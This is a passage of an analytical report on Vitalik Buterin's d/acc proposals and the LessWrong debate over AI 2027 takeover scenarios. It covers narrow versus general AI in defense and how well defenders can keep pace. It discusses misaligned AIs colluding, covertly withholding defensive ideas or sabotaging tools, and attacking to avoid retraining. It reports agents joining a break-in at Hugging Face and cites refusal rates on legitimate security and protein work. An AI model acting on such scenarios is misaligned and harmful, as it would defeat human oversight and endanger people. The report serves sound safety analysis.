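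The article adds practical objections to Buterin's side. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips that few organizations can afford, and blockchain software does not distribute those chips more widely. Groups that make decisions by online vote can take weeks to get enough voters, while AI changes within weeks or months. In many such groups, votes depend on how many digital tokens each member owns, so an AI company could buy influence over the people meant to supervise it.

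The objection about chips also weakens Verdon's argument. If only a few organizations can train leading models, speeding up competition among them need not bring in anyone else. One of them could also pull far ahead, because a small lead widens under super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose one company's AI starts 10 percent ahead of its rival's. If both grow at the same fixed rate, the lead stays at 10 percent. If each AI's growth rate is proportional to its ability, then by the time the rival's AI is 10 times as capable as it was at the start, the leader's is 11 times as capable as the rival's. Shortages of chips or electricity could prevent such growth, and rivals could catch up by copying published models. Open-source AI, which Verdon and Buterin both discussed, would therefore help his case more than speed alone.

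Even if Verdon is right that competition spreads power, it could spread power among AI systems and their owners while the rest of humanity loses control. E/acc's early essays, which Verdon helped write, expressed no special loyalty to biological life, and someone who shares that view may not consider a civilization run by machines a failure. Buterin considers it one, and he judges every path to superintelligence partly by whether humans would still make the decisions.

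## Which defenses need AI, and whether narrow tools are enough

Buterin's rule that people should steer AI matters a great deal for some defenses and not at all for others. An air filter contains no AI to steer, while an assistant that answers a superhuman persuader is AI through and through. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. Does the defense work without AI?
2. If AI helps, would a narrow tool do?
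3. Must the system act on its own, taking steps that nobody approves one by one?
4. Can people check its output cheaply?

The cost of checking an AI's output largely determines how much people have to trust it. Suppose one run costs $5 and gives a correct result one time in ten. If a check costs $1, a correct result costs $60 on average, which is (5 + 1) / 0.1. If a check takes an engineer's morning and costs $300, a correct result costs $3,050, and hiring an expert may be cheaper. A specialized tool that costs the same to run but is right half the time would cut this to $610. Even an unreliable model can therefore be useful when checking is cheap, but accuracy matters more as checking gets more expensive.

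Formal proofs come close to the ideal, because a program checks them and people need to read only the statement being proved. But *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford essay on formal methods, warns that shallow reading is still dangerous, because a person can feel confident about a statement without understanding it.

### Fifteen proposals sorted

The sorting below is this report's own, not Buterin's. Its entries are judgments, and better models could overturn some of them. A dash means the question does not apply because the defense needs no AI.

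| Proposal | Works without AI? | Would a narrow tool do? | Must it act on its own? | Cheap to check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, ventilation, ultraviolet lamps | Yes | – | – | – | Cleaning air takes no judgment |
| Solar panels, batteries, stored food, local radio | Yes | – | – | – | Fixed rules, such as charging before a storm, cover most needs |
| Sandboxes and small secure cores | Yes | – | – | – | The operating system or browser enforces fixed limits |
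| Zero-knowledge proofs of identity | Yes | – | – | – | Ordinary software makes and checks the proof |
| Spotting new pathogens in sewage | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Simple statistics can flag a growing fragment, but a laboratory must confirm the danger |
| Scanning news for outbreaks | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Officials can't read every language, but they can follow up a lead |
| Designing vaccines and other proteins | Partly | Yes | No | No | Specialized models produce designs, and only experiments and trials show whether they work |
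| Detecting drones | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | The task is recognizing sounds or images, and a guard can look at the picture |
| Finding software flaws | Partly | Disputed | For long stretches | Often | A working attack proves that a flaw exists, while a bare warning costs an expert's time |
| Writing proofs about programs | Partly | For some | For long stretches | Yes | The checker tests the proof, and people read the specification |
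| Writing Community Notes | Yes, but slowly | No | No | Partly | A post can be about anything, and raters judge the note but may share its blind spots |
| Trading in small prediction markets | Partly | No | Yes | Yes, but late | Questions cover every subject, the rewards are too small for people, and the event settles the bet |
| Warning about scams | Partly | Often | No | Partly | Lists catch known scams, while new ones may need an understanding of the conversation |
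| Answering a superhuman persuader | No | No | No | No | The assistant needs broad knowledge, and its user can't easily tell whether it is loyal |
| Installing lamps and sensors nationwide within months | No | No | Yes | Yes | Crews could do it over years, and inspectors can see whether a lamp works |

The physical defenses mostly need little AI, and narrow tools suit detection and molecular design. General models matter most for code and public debate, although sandboxes protect computers without any AI. Lamps are a physical defense, but Buterin relies on AI to install them in time.

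In January 2025, Buterin wrote that an AI might take over the world by hacking our computers, creating a plague, or persuading us to trust it or distrust one another. Defenses against a plague need the least AI. General models help a great deal in defending against hacking, and people can often check the results. Defending against persuasion takes a general model whose work is hard to check, so a disloyal model would do the most harm there.

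### Proteins: general models operate the narrow tools

Recent research on protein design has largely focused on how well a general model can operate specialized software. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) describes an agent that uses a general language model to run Rosetta, a long-established program for modeling proteins. The paper compares the agent with two specialized models: ProteinMPNN, which chooses a chain of amino acids to fit a given shape, and BoltzGen, which generates whole proteins.

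No method was best on every measure. On one measure, the change in how much of the protein forms spirals, the difference between the agent and ProteinMPNN could have been due to chance. That doesn't prove the two are equally good, but it gives no reason to replace the specialized model. ProteinMPNN and BoltzGen also cost almost nothing to run compared with the agent. The agent sometimes got stuck alternating between wrong commands because it could see only its last two exchanges with the program. A smaller model, Qwen3 30B, issued valid commands less often than the leading models. A local laboratory that can't afford the best general model may therefore do better with the specialized tools alone.

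A general model is also limited to the instructions that the specialized model accepts. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) introduces Prompteina, a specialized model that takes more detailed requests. For instance, an agent can tell it how large an area of the new protein should touch the target, which two competitors, RFdiffusion3 and BoltzGen, do not allow. The researchers tested Prompteina and three rivals on 20 targets, running the rivals both with and without an agent. They treated choosing the instructions and generating the protein as separate skills.

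Agents make mistakes that a biologist would probably catch. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) describes an agent that had to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. It produced a structure with a binder of 60 amino acids and a second chain of 65, but it did not tell the next tool which chain to work on and ended up with a "binder" 65 amino acids long. The paper concludes that stronger agents differ from weaker ones more in how well they keep track of the design and check the requirements before submitting it than in which tools they choose. When agents changed the limit on how many candidate proteins to retrieve, they lowered it about twice as often as they raised it, which saved time but reduced quality.

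The same benchmark gives a reason not to dismiss general knowledge. In tests with and without tools, what a model already knew about proteins affected how it used the tools. Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could name the short sequence that lets potassium through a cell's channels and keeps other particles out.

Antibodies are the closest of these examples to medicine. *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) tested six models from the Claude and GPT families on improving an antibody by editing its sequence. It measured whether each agent followed its instructions and whether the edited antibody was predicted to bind its target more tightly. Several agents working together performed about as well as Bayesian optimization, an earlier specialized method that uses previous results to choose the next design to try. These results are computer predictions, and a design that scores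 well on a computer can fail in a test tube, so they show only that general models can match one established method at the cheapest stage of the work.

The clearest advantage of general models is that they help people who don't know how to use the specialized tools, including attackers. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 leading general models on tasks such as retrieving a protein's structure, generating a sequence and validating the design. Seven refused every task. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, scored highest. Cai and colleagues conclude that general models can substantially lower the barriers to protein design, though the models plan inconsistently.

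For d/acc, those refusals are a drawback as well as a safeguard. A volunteer designing an open-source vaccine could find that nearly half of the models won't help, and would have no say in the rules behind the refusals. ProteinMPNN does not refuse anyone, including an attacker who has the skill to use it.

### Software flaws: the evidence points both ways

The case for specialized tools is stronger in the search for software flaws, but comparisons with general models have produced conflicting results. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested six leading general models and two specialized ones. In one part of the test, the models read source code function by function, and in the other they probed running web applications without seeing the code.

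The general models found only 4 to 8 percent of the known flaws. Specialized agents with a built-in, structured method for testing a system's defenses detected more than 50 percent within individual types of flaw. The first figure covers all known flaws and the second covers them type by type, so the two don't show that the specialized agents were ten times better. Some of the gain may also come from the method, which a general model could follow if given the same steps.

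General models also raised false alarms at rates of 10 to 50 percent when they read code. If that is the share of sound functions they flagged, a program with 10,000 sound functions would produce at least 1,000 false alarms for a person to examine. GPT-5.4 also refused legitimate security work in two or three of every five runs. The paper argues for specialized models, and its results show at least that a general model with no method is a poor replacement for a security team.

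*Revisiting Vul-RAG* (2026) found a much smaller gap. Vul-RAG gives a language model descriptions of similar past flaws before the model judges a piece of code. Replacing a model specialized in code with a general one, Qwen2.5-32B, lowered performance by one percentage point. The paper suggests that the descriptions make up for the general model's lack of training on code.

However, none of the models in that study did well. The best score was 0.29 on a measure that counts a success only when the model correctly labels both the flawed version of the code and the repaired one. Flipping a coin for each version would score 0.25 on average. Specialized training added little to a method that barely worked with models of this size, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models.

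A narrow tool can also come from a general one. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) argues for a small model that only looks for security flaws in software. General models are very large because they have to handle many kinds of tasks, and they may lack detailed knowledge of security. The paper proposes training the small model on the written reasoning of large ones, a method called distillation. This suits d/acc because a volunteer could run the small model on modest hardware. But a community that relies on such tools still depends on whoever builds the large models.

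Defenders have favored general models in 2026. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, writes that nearly every security researcher he knows now uses language models, and that AI-assisted bug-finding stopped being an experiment toward the end of 2025. He also reports more attacks. He writes for a security company, but his account fits Mozilla's experience with Mythos, a general model. Mozilla was not running a comparison, so its result doesn't show what a specialized tool would have found with the same time and money.

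Buterin expects general AI ability to help with proofs as well. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he argued in September 2026 that an AI able to prove the hardest theorems in mathematics could also prove that a complicated program is secure. He added that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. A famous theorem usually has a short statement that mathematicians have examined for decades, so success in mathematics is better evidence that AI can write security proofs than that people will correctly define what needs to be proved.

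### Outbreaks: no fair contest yet

Nobody seems to have run a comparable test of specialized and general models for outbreak detection. A researcher could run EPIWATCH and a general model on old news reports and count each one's days of warning and false alarms. But the general model's training data probably includes accounts of what happened next. If it flags a December 2019 report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, it may be relying on later text about Covid rather than on the report itself. A narrow classifier trained only on earlier reports would not have this advantage. A fair comparison would require running both on live news for several years, and there might be few serious outbreaks in that time.

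Until someone does this, the argument for a narrow tool is that the software only has to pick out suspicious reports, which officials then investigate. A general model might interpret ambiguous local rumors better, so health agencies could use one to read the reports that the narrow tool selects.

### From a possible ban to the second-strongest AI

Buterin's essays differ on how much AI is needed for defense. In 2023, after describing his polls, he asked whether people might prefer agreements "banning extremely advanced AI research outright (perhaps with exceptions for biomedical AI)". Developers would have to publish any models the ban allowed, which would reduce the profit motive and widen access. He was asking what would be popular and did not work out a policy. In the rest of the essay, he similarly called for tools that strengthen human thinking and treated independent superintelligence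 as something to avoid.

The biomedical exception mostly fits the table, because the medical defenses rely on narrow tools. A ban would hurt software defense more, because developers would lose the general models that now find flaws for them, though attackers would lose them too if everyone obeyed. One weakness of the exception is that it would also allow models that can design viruses.

Buterin's July 2025 reply to *AI 2027* assumed that defenders would have very capable AI. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he wrote, "the world's second-strongest AI" can fit buildings with lamps, sensors and filters by the same year. The personal analyzers he wanted would also have to be nearly as capable as their opponent. A world that had banned extremely advanced AI would have neither an AI able to do that work by 2030 nor analyzers that capable.

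Buterin's 2023 and 2025 positions conflict more sharply over whether rival AIs can stay in balance. In 2023 he feared that the strongest AI might pull ahead permanently. The defenses he described in 2025 require the second-strongest AI to stay close behind. He still had the earlier fear, and wrote that defense is unrealistic in worlds where one developer gets far ahead, but he now thought people could influence the gap by spreading the technology.

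One way to reconcile the essays is to read the reply as conditional. Buterin expects superintelligence later than 2027, and he accepted the scenario's assumptions to ask what would happen if both sides gained superhuman powers. In the same essay, he said that slowing superintelligence was still good, and that openly publishing a frontier model does not by itself make speeding up frontier AI good. On this reading, he prefers that nobody build superintelligence soon, but if somebody does, he wants defenders to have something close to it. These preferences can still conflict, because work that keeps a second developer near the frontier also makes a halt harder to agree on.

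Another way is to use a general model without making it an agent. A developer can ask the model for a proof, run the checker and decide what to do with the result. This keeps to the 2023 preference for tools while using the strongest model available, and it works for proofs, many software flaws and draft notes. It does not work for an AI that fits a whole country's buildings with lamps in a few months, because nobody could approve each purchase and work order in that time. It also does not settle whether a personal analyzer is loyal, because a user who makes every decision herself may still rely on information the analyzer selected.

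Buterin's plans for Ethereum also go beyond tools. In February 2026, the same month he criticized a developer's agent, he described bots that hire and pay other bots, post security deposits and settle disputes on the blockchain, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026). A deposit gives a bot's owner something to lose, but the penalty comes only after the bot has acted badly.

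By October 2026 Buterin was backing a compromise, a general model without the most dangerous skills. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he praised Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, for leaving advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. He considers it much less harmful to restrict what a model can do than to restrict who may use it, and he wants people to use the time this gains to review old code and verify new code. But finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, so a volunteer who relied on such a model might get less help with that review.

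Buterin moves further from the ban in his newest essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He objects to a plan under which safety-minded companies would race ahead, pause just before AI becomes dangerous, make one system safe and release it at the last possible moment. He sympathizes with the laboratories in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, but says he has only medium confidence in his views. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also argued for wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight AI. He still opposes a monopoly on advanced AI, as he did in 2023, but the ban he floated then would have stopped every developer at the same point, and broader access would let many more of them approach it.

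## Whether defenders can keep up with the most advanced AI

Buterin's case for spreading open-weight AI rests largely on an argument in his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI would soon surpass humans, but disputed the scenario's last step, in which the leading AI kills everyone and meets almost no resistance. He thinks the outcome would depend partly on what defenders had when such an AI arrived. Several people who replied on LessWrong expected defenders to have very little, because the same few AIs would have designed everything.

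### Why Buterin doubts a clean victory

In the ending he examines, one misaligned AI already controls the world. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

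Vitalik Buterin objects that in this story the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also forecasts cures for cancer and even aging by 2029. His argument has five steps:

1. The leading AI would not be alone in gaining new powers, because the second-strongest AI would gain them too.
2. Defenders could use that second AI to put his layered defenses against airborne disease in place by 2030.
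3. Sensors that can read the genetic material of unknown viruses would probably raise an alarm before a silent disease reached everyone.
4. An attack would therefore have a high chance of failing at least partly.
5. An AI that already holds a powerful position would have much to lose from a failed attack, so it would not try one.

He admits that the biological part of the argument doesn't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, which the scenario expects from 2029. He thinks neither could kill everyone suddenly and finds it easier to see how people would defend against them. He also expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous almost whatever people do, and his standard is only that the attacker should face a serious risk of failure.

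The fifth step depends on what the AI expects if it does nothing. Suppose it values complete control at 100 and a failed attack at 0. If it expects 60 from staying peaceful, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 60 percent, so defenses that keep the chance at 40 percent would deter it. An AI that expects its makers to retrain or replace it might expect only 5 from waiting, and it would attack even with a 10 percent chance of success. Deterrence works on an AI that is content with its position, which is the case Buterin describes, but it may fail on one that expects to be retrained or replaced soon. A patient AI could also wait until its odds improved.

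Kokotajlo partly agreed. He suspected that events would be messier than *AI 2027* describes, and said the writers had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. But he distinguished between preventing a single strike that kills everyone and preventing the AI from winning a war. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still face a huge force of robots and drones built in American and Chinese factories. An AI that expected to win the longer war might lose little besides time if its first strike failed, so it would have less reason to hold back.

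### Three conditions for the defense to work

Buterin says his countermeasures can protect more than a small community of hobbyists only if three conditions hold:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control all of them.
- The leading AI cannot hack every other country's or city's defenses and disable them at once.
- The leading AI does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

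He thinks the condition about physical security could go either way. Some police forces answer to a national command and others to a town, and AI may force governments to rebuild all of them within a few years. Governments could "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American data-analysis company, or they could combine locally developed and open-source systems. On the hacking condition, he expects developers with good tools to find flaws in their own software before attackers find them. He contrasts this with the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables nearly every human ship except those without networks. For the condition about public information, he relies on varied media and personal AI assistants.

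Lukas Finnveden, a researcher commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that local police with AI could stand up to a national military with AI. He thought the government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo expected the government to refuse, because using several systems would slow it down in a race against China and because by then it would have spent years believing that the leading company's AI was trustworthy. He also expected that AI to be better than any human at politics and to lobby for the arrangement it preferred.

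All three conditions have to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three holding would be only 34 percent. But they are probably linked, because one mistake could break them all. A government that wrongly trusted the leading AI might let it run the police, write the software and advise the public. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether officials would trust a single AI that much.

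### "Armor the sheep"

Buterin drew seven policy conclusions, and three of them match what most AI safety advocates already want. He favors slowing the arrival of superintelligence, requiring AI companies to be more open about their work, and researching how to make AI behave well, as long as that research does not become a way to make AI more capable.

His other conclusions follow from the idea that a single dominant AI is itself a danger. He thinks defense is hopeless where one developer is far ahead, so it becomes riskier to oppose open-weight models, to race to beat China, or to hold the common belief that a well-meaning person should join a leading laboratory to help it win faster. He also supports efforts such as Public AI, which aim to make AI widely available, partly so that the people who run essential infrastructure have good tools and can act quickly.

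Finally, Buterin concludes that defense should rely more on armoring the sheep and less on hunting down all the wolves, meaning finding dangerous people or machines before they act. Discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some future invention could let a small group destroy civilization, often assume that one dominant power would have to watch everyone. Buterin gives two reasons against this. In a world without a dominant power, measures that one country takes to protect itself frighten the others, which respond in kind. A powerful AI could also take over a central monitoring system and use it to attack the people being monitored. An air filter in a school does not frighten a neighboring country, and an AI that seized it would gain very little.

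In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, Buterin calls guardrails meant to make AI refuse dangerous requests a weak solution that people can easily work around. He warns that this approach could end with governments banning open-source systems or backing one approved company.

Kokotajlo perhaps rejected only the conclusion about armoring the sheep. He agreed that armor is better when people have the choice, but argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because nobody could give everyone body armor that stops every attack. He wanted to choose between the two approaches case by case. For superintelligence, he thought the best strategy was to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time were trustworthy, and that people might tolerate weaker ones that were not.

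Protective measures such as clean air also help when they are incomplete, while policing can fail if it misses a single attacker. If clean air cut transmission by a factor of 4 in the places where 80 percent of it occurs, total transmission would still fall by a factor of 2.5. If police caught 80 percent of the people trying to release a deadly plague, the other 20 percent would still be free to release it. For threats that a single attacker can carry out, this favors Buterin's approach, but only where such protective measures exist.

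### Who would make the defenders' technology

Buterin's argument depends on a strong AI working for the defenders. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to buy, ally with or crush their competitors during 2028. He expected cures for cancer and aging to still appear, but nearly all of them would come from two groups of AIs, one American and one Chinese. If those two groups made a deal, they could exclude the rest of the world.

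He granted that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including a biological one. But he feared that a rival six months behind would lose, since the stronger AI might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or sabotage the weaker one's work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of them would also need a trustworthy AI, but he expected the work of making it trustworthy to set that company back by more than three months, so the most careful company would tend to fall too far behind to help protect everyone.

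Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan humans could examine in advance. He also argued that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would come from AI, and all the best AIs would belong to one coalition. Those AIs could fail to invent a defense that stood in their way, or deliver a poor version of it. Buterin imagines a wearable device that would print and inject medicine as soon as its wearer caught an infection, but that device would come from the same AIs that had planned the infection.

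A commenter called Viliam suggested that a dishonest AI could design a virus slightly different from all others, then sell filters that stop everything except that virus. Ordinary filters would be hard to rig like this because they trap particles by size, regardless of which germ they carry. Tests and vaccines that target particular germs would be easier to sabotage. A d/acc program meant to guard against dishonest AI should therefore favor simple defenses that people can check themselves, most of which need no AI.

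Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought the AI would struggle to withhold good ideas without anyone noticing. Employees at the leading company could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop. Davidson hoped such training would carry over to other tasks, but doubted that a company would go to this much trouble.

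Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. He argued that if OpenAI's leaders cared greatly about preventing a concentration of power, they would be spending money on better ways to govern the company and lobbying to make those methods mandatory. They are not, but outsiders disagree about what the company should do, so this does not convince them that it has bad intentions. An AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it.

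Finnveden thought this comparison underrated the company's power over its AI. A few nonprofits could not change OpenAI much, but the American government and most of civil society together could, and he thought a united company had that kind of power over its own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that an entire company that distrusted its AI would be a different situation, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried employees below them. Davidson's test would therefore work best where people already had doubts about the AI.

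### Whether rival AIs would side with people

Having several strong AIs would not help if they cooperated against humanity. Finnveden thought that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Demski pointed out that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might have the same faults. Some AIs have already cooperated. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, though these agents all came from one company.

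A commenter called GideonF suggested that an AI plotting with others to overthrow humanity might do better by betraying them. If three AIs succeeded, each would get about a third of the resources, but humans could offer one of them 80 percent to help defeat the other two. If the plot were certain to succeed, the AI would prefer the human offer only if it saw at least a 42 percent chance (a third divided by 80 percent) that it and the humans would win and that the humans would keep their promise.

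Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought any such deal would be worthless to people because they could not enforce it and the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Ruthenis expected that if people asked the AI for tools to verify its promises, it would supply tools with hidden defects.

Davidson was more hopeful because a single informer could expose the plot. He added that people can back their promises with courts and contracts, while conspirators who plan to break the law have less reason to trust each other, which is why revolutionaries often turn on one another. Finnveden replied that humans had a less than 50 percent chance of making a generous offer, even if one would prevent a takeover. He also thought people would eventually be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would learn to make useful deals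 while humans might not, but said some AIs might settle for far less than 80 percent, which a few people could offer without all of humanity agreeing.

### Why one AI might leave the others behind

Buterin himself doubted in 2023 that rival AIs would remain equally strong, partly because Ethereum's leading program had lost ground only after people worked to reduce its share. He described Ethereum as an attempt at an old libertarian dream, a market in which social pressure prevents monopoly so the government doesn't have to. Its members also try to limit the largest pools of invested currency and spread the network across more countries. Buterin added that many ordinary markets have proved to be natural monopolies, in which one supplier tends to win unless somebody intervenes.

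People put pressure on Ethereum's leading program without having to overpower it, because users could install a competing program and the old one could not stop them. But Buterin argued that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no remaining force can restore the balance.

He told 80,000 Hours that the worst case would be a sudden leap. The first developer to discover nanotechnology, or a way to increase its computing power a hundredfold, could immediately use it to find further improvements before anyone else. Rivals that had been level a week earlier would then be far behind.

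Rivals can also fall further behind without a sudden leap by the leader, even if the delay between them stays the same. Suppose a rival always reaches the leader's level six months later. If the leader's ability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 2.8, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 64. A rival could therefore manage with a six-month delay at today's pace but not during rapid self-improvement.

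### How far open-weight models trail

Buterin wants to keep the gap small partly by spreading the technology, so it matters how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. They appear to trail by a lot in hacking. iProUP reports on a joint evaluation from July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model until June. iProUP also reports that Kimi K3's offensive skills were deliberately reduced, which may explain part of the difference.

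The gap in general ability looks smaller. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi put its own best open-weight model at 46.3 and Kimi K3 at 44 on that index. The two tests use different scales, so the comparison is rough. Neither gap can be converted to a lag in months without knowing when the best closed models first reached the open models' current scores.

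Closed companies are much closer to one another. On 7 September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index at 53. This is roughly the situation Kokotajlo hoped for, but he wanted it to last while AI was rapidly improving itself. The scores cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a stronger one in internal use.

The same lag that weakens defenders against a dominant AI protects them against ordinary criminals. If open-weight models take a year to match the best closed ones, owners of old software have up to a year to fix flaws that closed models find before anyone can download an AI that finds them too. Volunteers already remove safeguards from published models, as the commenter yonathan_arbel noted on Kokotajlo's post. Buterin's praise for Kimi 3.1 showed that he wants this delay too. He therefore needs open models that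 lag enough in dangerous skills to give people time but stay close enough in everything else to help defenders. Kimi K3's scores fit that description better than those of a model equally behind in both.

### A lag of months and a rollout of years

Davidson thought that a six-month lag "seems fine", because broad physical infrastructure takes years to build, and so would an AI takeover. To test his argument, suppose defenders need three years to fit every building with lamps and sensors, working at a steady pace. They start only when their own AI reaches the level at which the leading AI began preparing its attack. The table gives the share of buildings finished when the attack comes.

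| Time the attacker needs to prepare | Defenders' AI has no lag | 6-month lag | 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as for a pathogen | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 years, as for a robot army | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 4 years, but robots make both sides build ten times faster | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Davidson's view holds when the attacker also needs years. If the attacker needs four years to prepare, a six-month lag makes no difference, because the defenders still finish half a year early. If the attack takes three months, the lag hardly matters either, but only because even defenders with an equally strong AI would have finished just 8 percent of buildings.

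The bottom row supports Kokotajlo. If robots speed up all construction tenfold, the attacker needs about five months to prepare and the defenders need less than four to install everything, but defenders who start six months late will have installed nothing when the attack comes. Buterin relies on very fast construction to explain how people could install so many lamps by 2030, but the same speed makes a lag of a few months far more dangerous, unless the lag shrinks too.

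Defenders can avoid much of this problem by starting before they have a strong AI. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps already exist. If people began installing them two years before the leading AI could attack, they would cover 75 percent of buildings against a three-month attack. If they waited, they would cover 8 percent, even if their AI had no lag. The lag matters most for defenses that nobody has invented yet, such as a vaccine against a new pathogen.

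Past changes suggest that three years is optimistic. In 2005, researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method that websites used to prove their identity, but the main browsers didn't stop accepting it until 2017. In 2016, the American standards agency NIST asked for proposals for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. It published the first finished standards in 2024, and the government aimed to complete most of its own move by 2035. Both projects involved software, which is easier to replace than air ducts. However, they went slowly partly because the danger seemed distant, and people may work faster when they are frightened.

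Mowshowitz (2026) described a test of whether defenders can keep up in *AI #197*. By early December 2026, American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had issued another. The agencies and companies all urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. Mowshowitz was still waiting for the situation to become clearer but advised readers to upgrade.

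Defenders may also have less time than Buterin assumed. He wrote that the length of task an AI can complete alone was doubling about every seven months, and that it would reach a whole human career in the mid-2030s. He also said his arguments become stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time at roughly four months. Starting from tasks of about an hour in early 2025, a career of 80,000 hours is about 16 doublings away. That would take until about 2034 at seven months per doubling, or until the middle of 2030 at four. The trend may slow, and nobody can yet measure how well AI does on tasks that long.

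Buterin considers it a fair criticism that the defenses he proposes matter most if superintelligence is 50 years away and may come too late if it is five. He told 80,000 Hours that he gives some probability to five years, some to 50 and some to 500, so he thinks people should work on all three scenarios. By this reasoning, the value of a defense that takes ten years to install depends on how likely it is that superintelligence is at least ten years away.

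### Whether a careful company should hold the lead

One way to get more time is to let a responsible company stay ahead and warn everyone else. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defended a version of this in his late 2026 post "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the advice that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should resign and publicly explain why. Alexander wanted to keep open what he calls Plan C, which is to race ahead and then pause. Buterin opposed that plan in his November essay.

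Buterin finds Plan C hard to distinguish from the openly nationalist case for racing, since both require people who consider themselves good to reach powerful AI first. He borrows a distinction from one of Alexander's older essays, which called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin sees Plan C as the opposite of the asymmetric methods Alexander used to recommend, since a reckless company sincerely convinced of its good intentions would also follow it.

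According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin also thinks Plan C depends on uncertain judgments about whether anyone can make advanced AI safe, whether a company would keep its promises under intense competition, and whether rivals would cooperate with a company that had pulled ahead. If several companies followed it, each could see the others' decisions as dangerous, and they would end up in an arms race. He would rather combine publicly available models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Publishing models would reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people defensive tools.

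Mowshowitz (2026) also criticizes Alexander, but from a different position, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. He notes that Alexander still supports a worldwide pause, so their practical differences are smaller than they appear.

The warnings about cryptography support Alexander's side on one point. Mowshowitz expects AI to keep gaining abilities that nobody anticipated, and he thinks some of the consequences could be terrifying, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. If an open-weight model had been the first to break a widely used form of encryption, criminals could have downloaded it before anyone had time to upgrade. Buterin could answer that a lead protects the public only when the leading company gives a warning. The companies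 that signed the statement on cryptography were urging others to adopt a defense, but a company with a decisive lead would have less reason to do so.

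## Slowing AI when defense is not enough: liability and a compute pause

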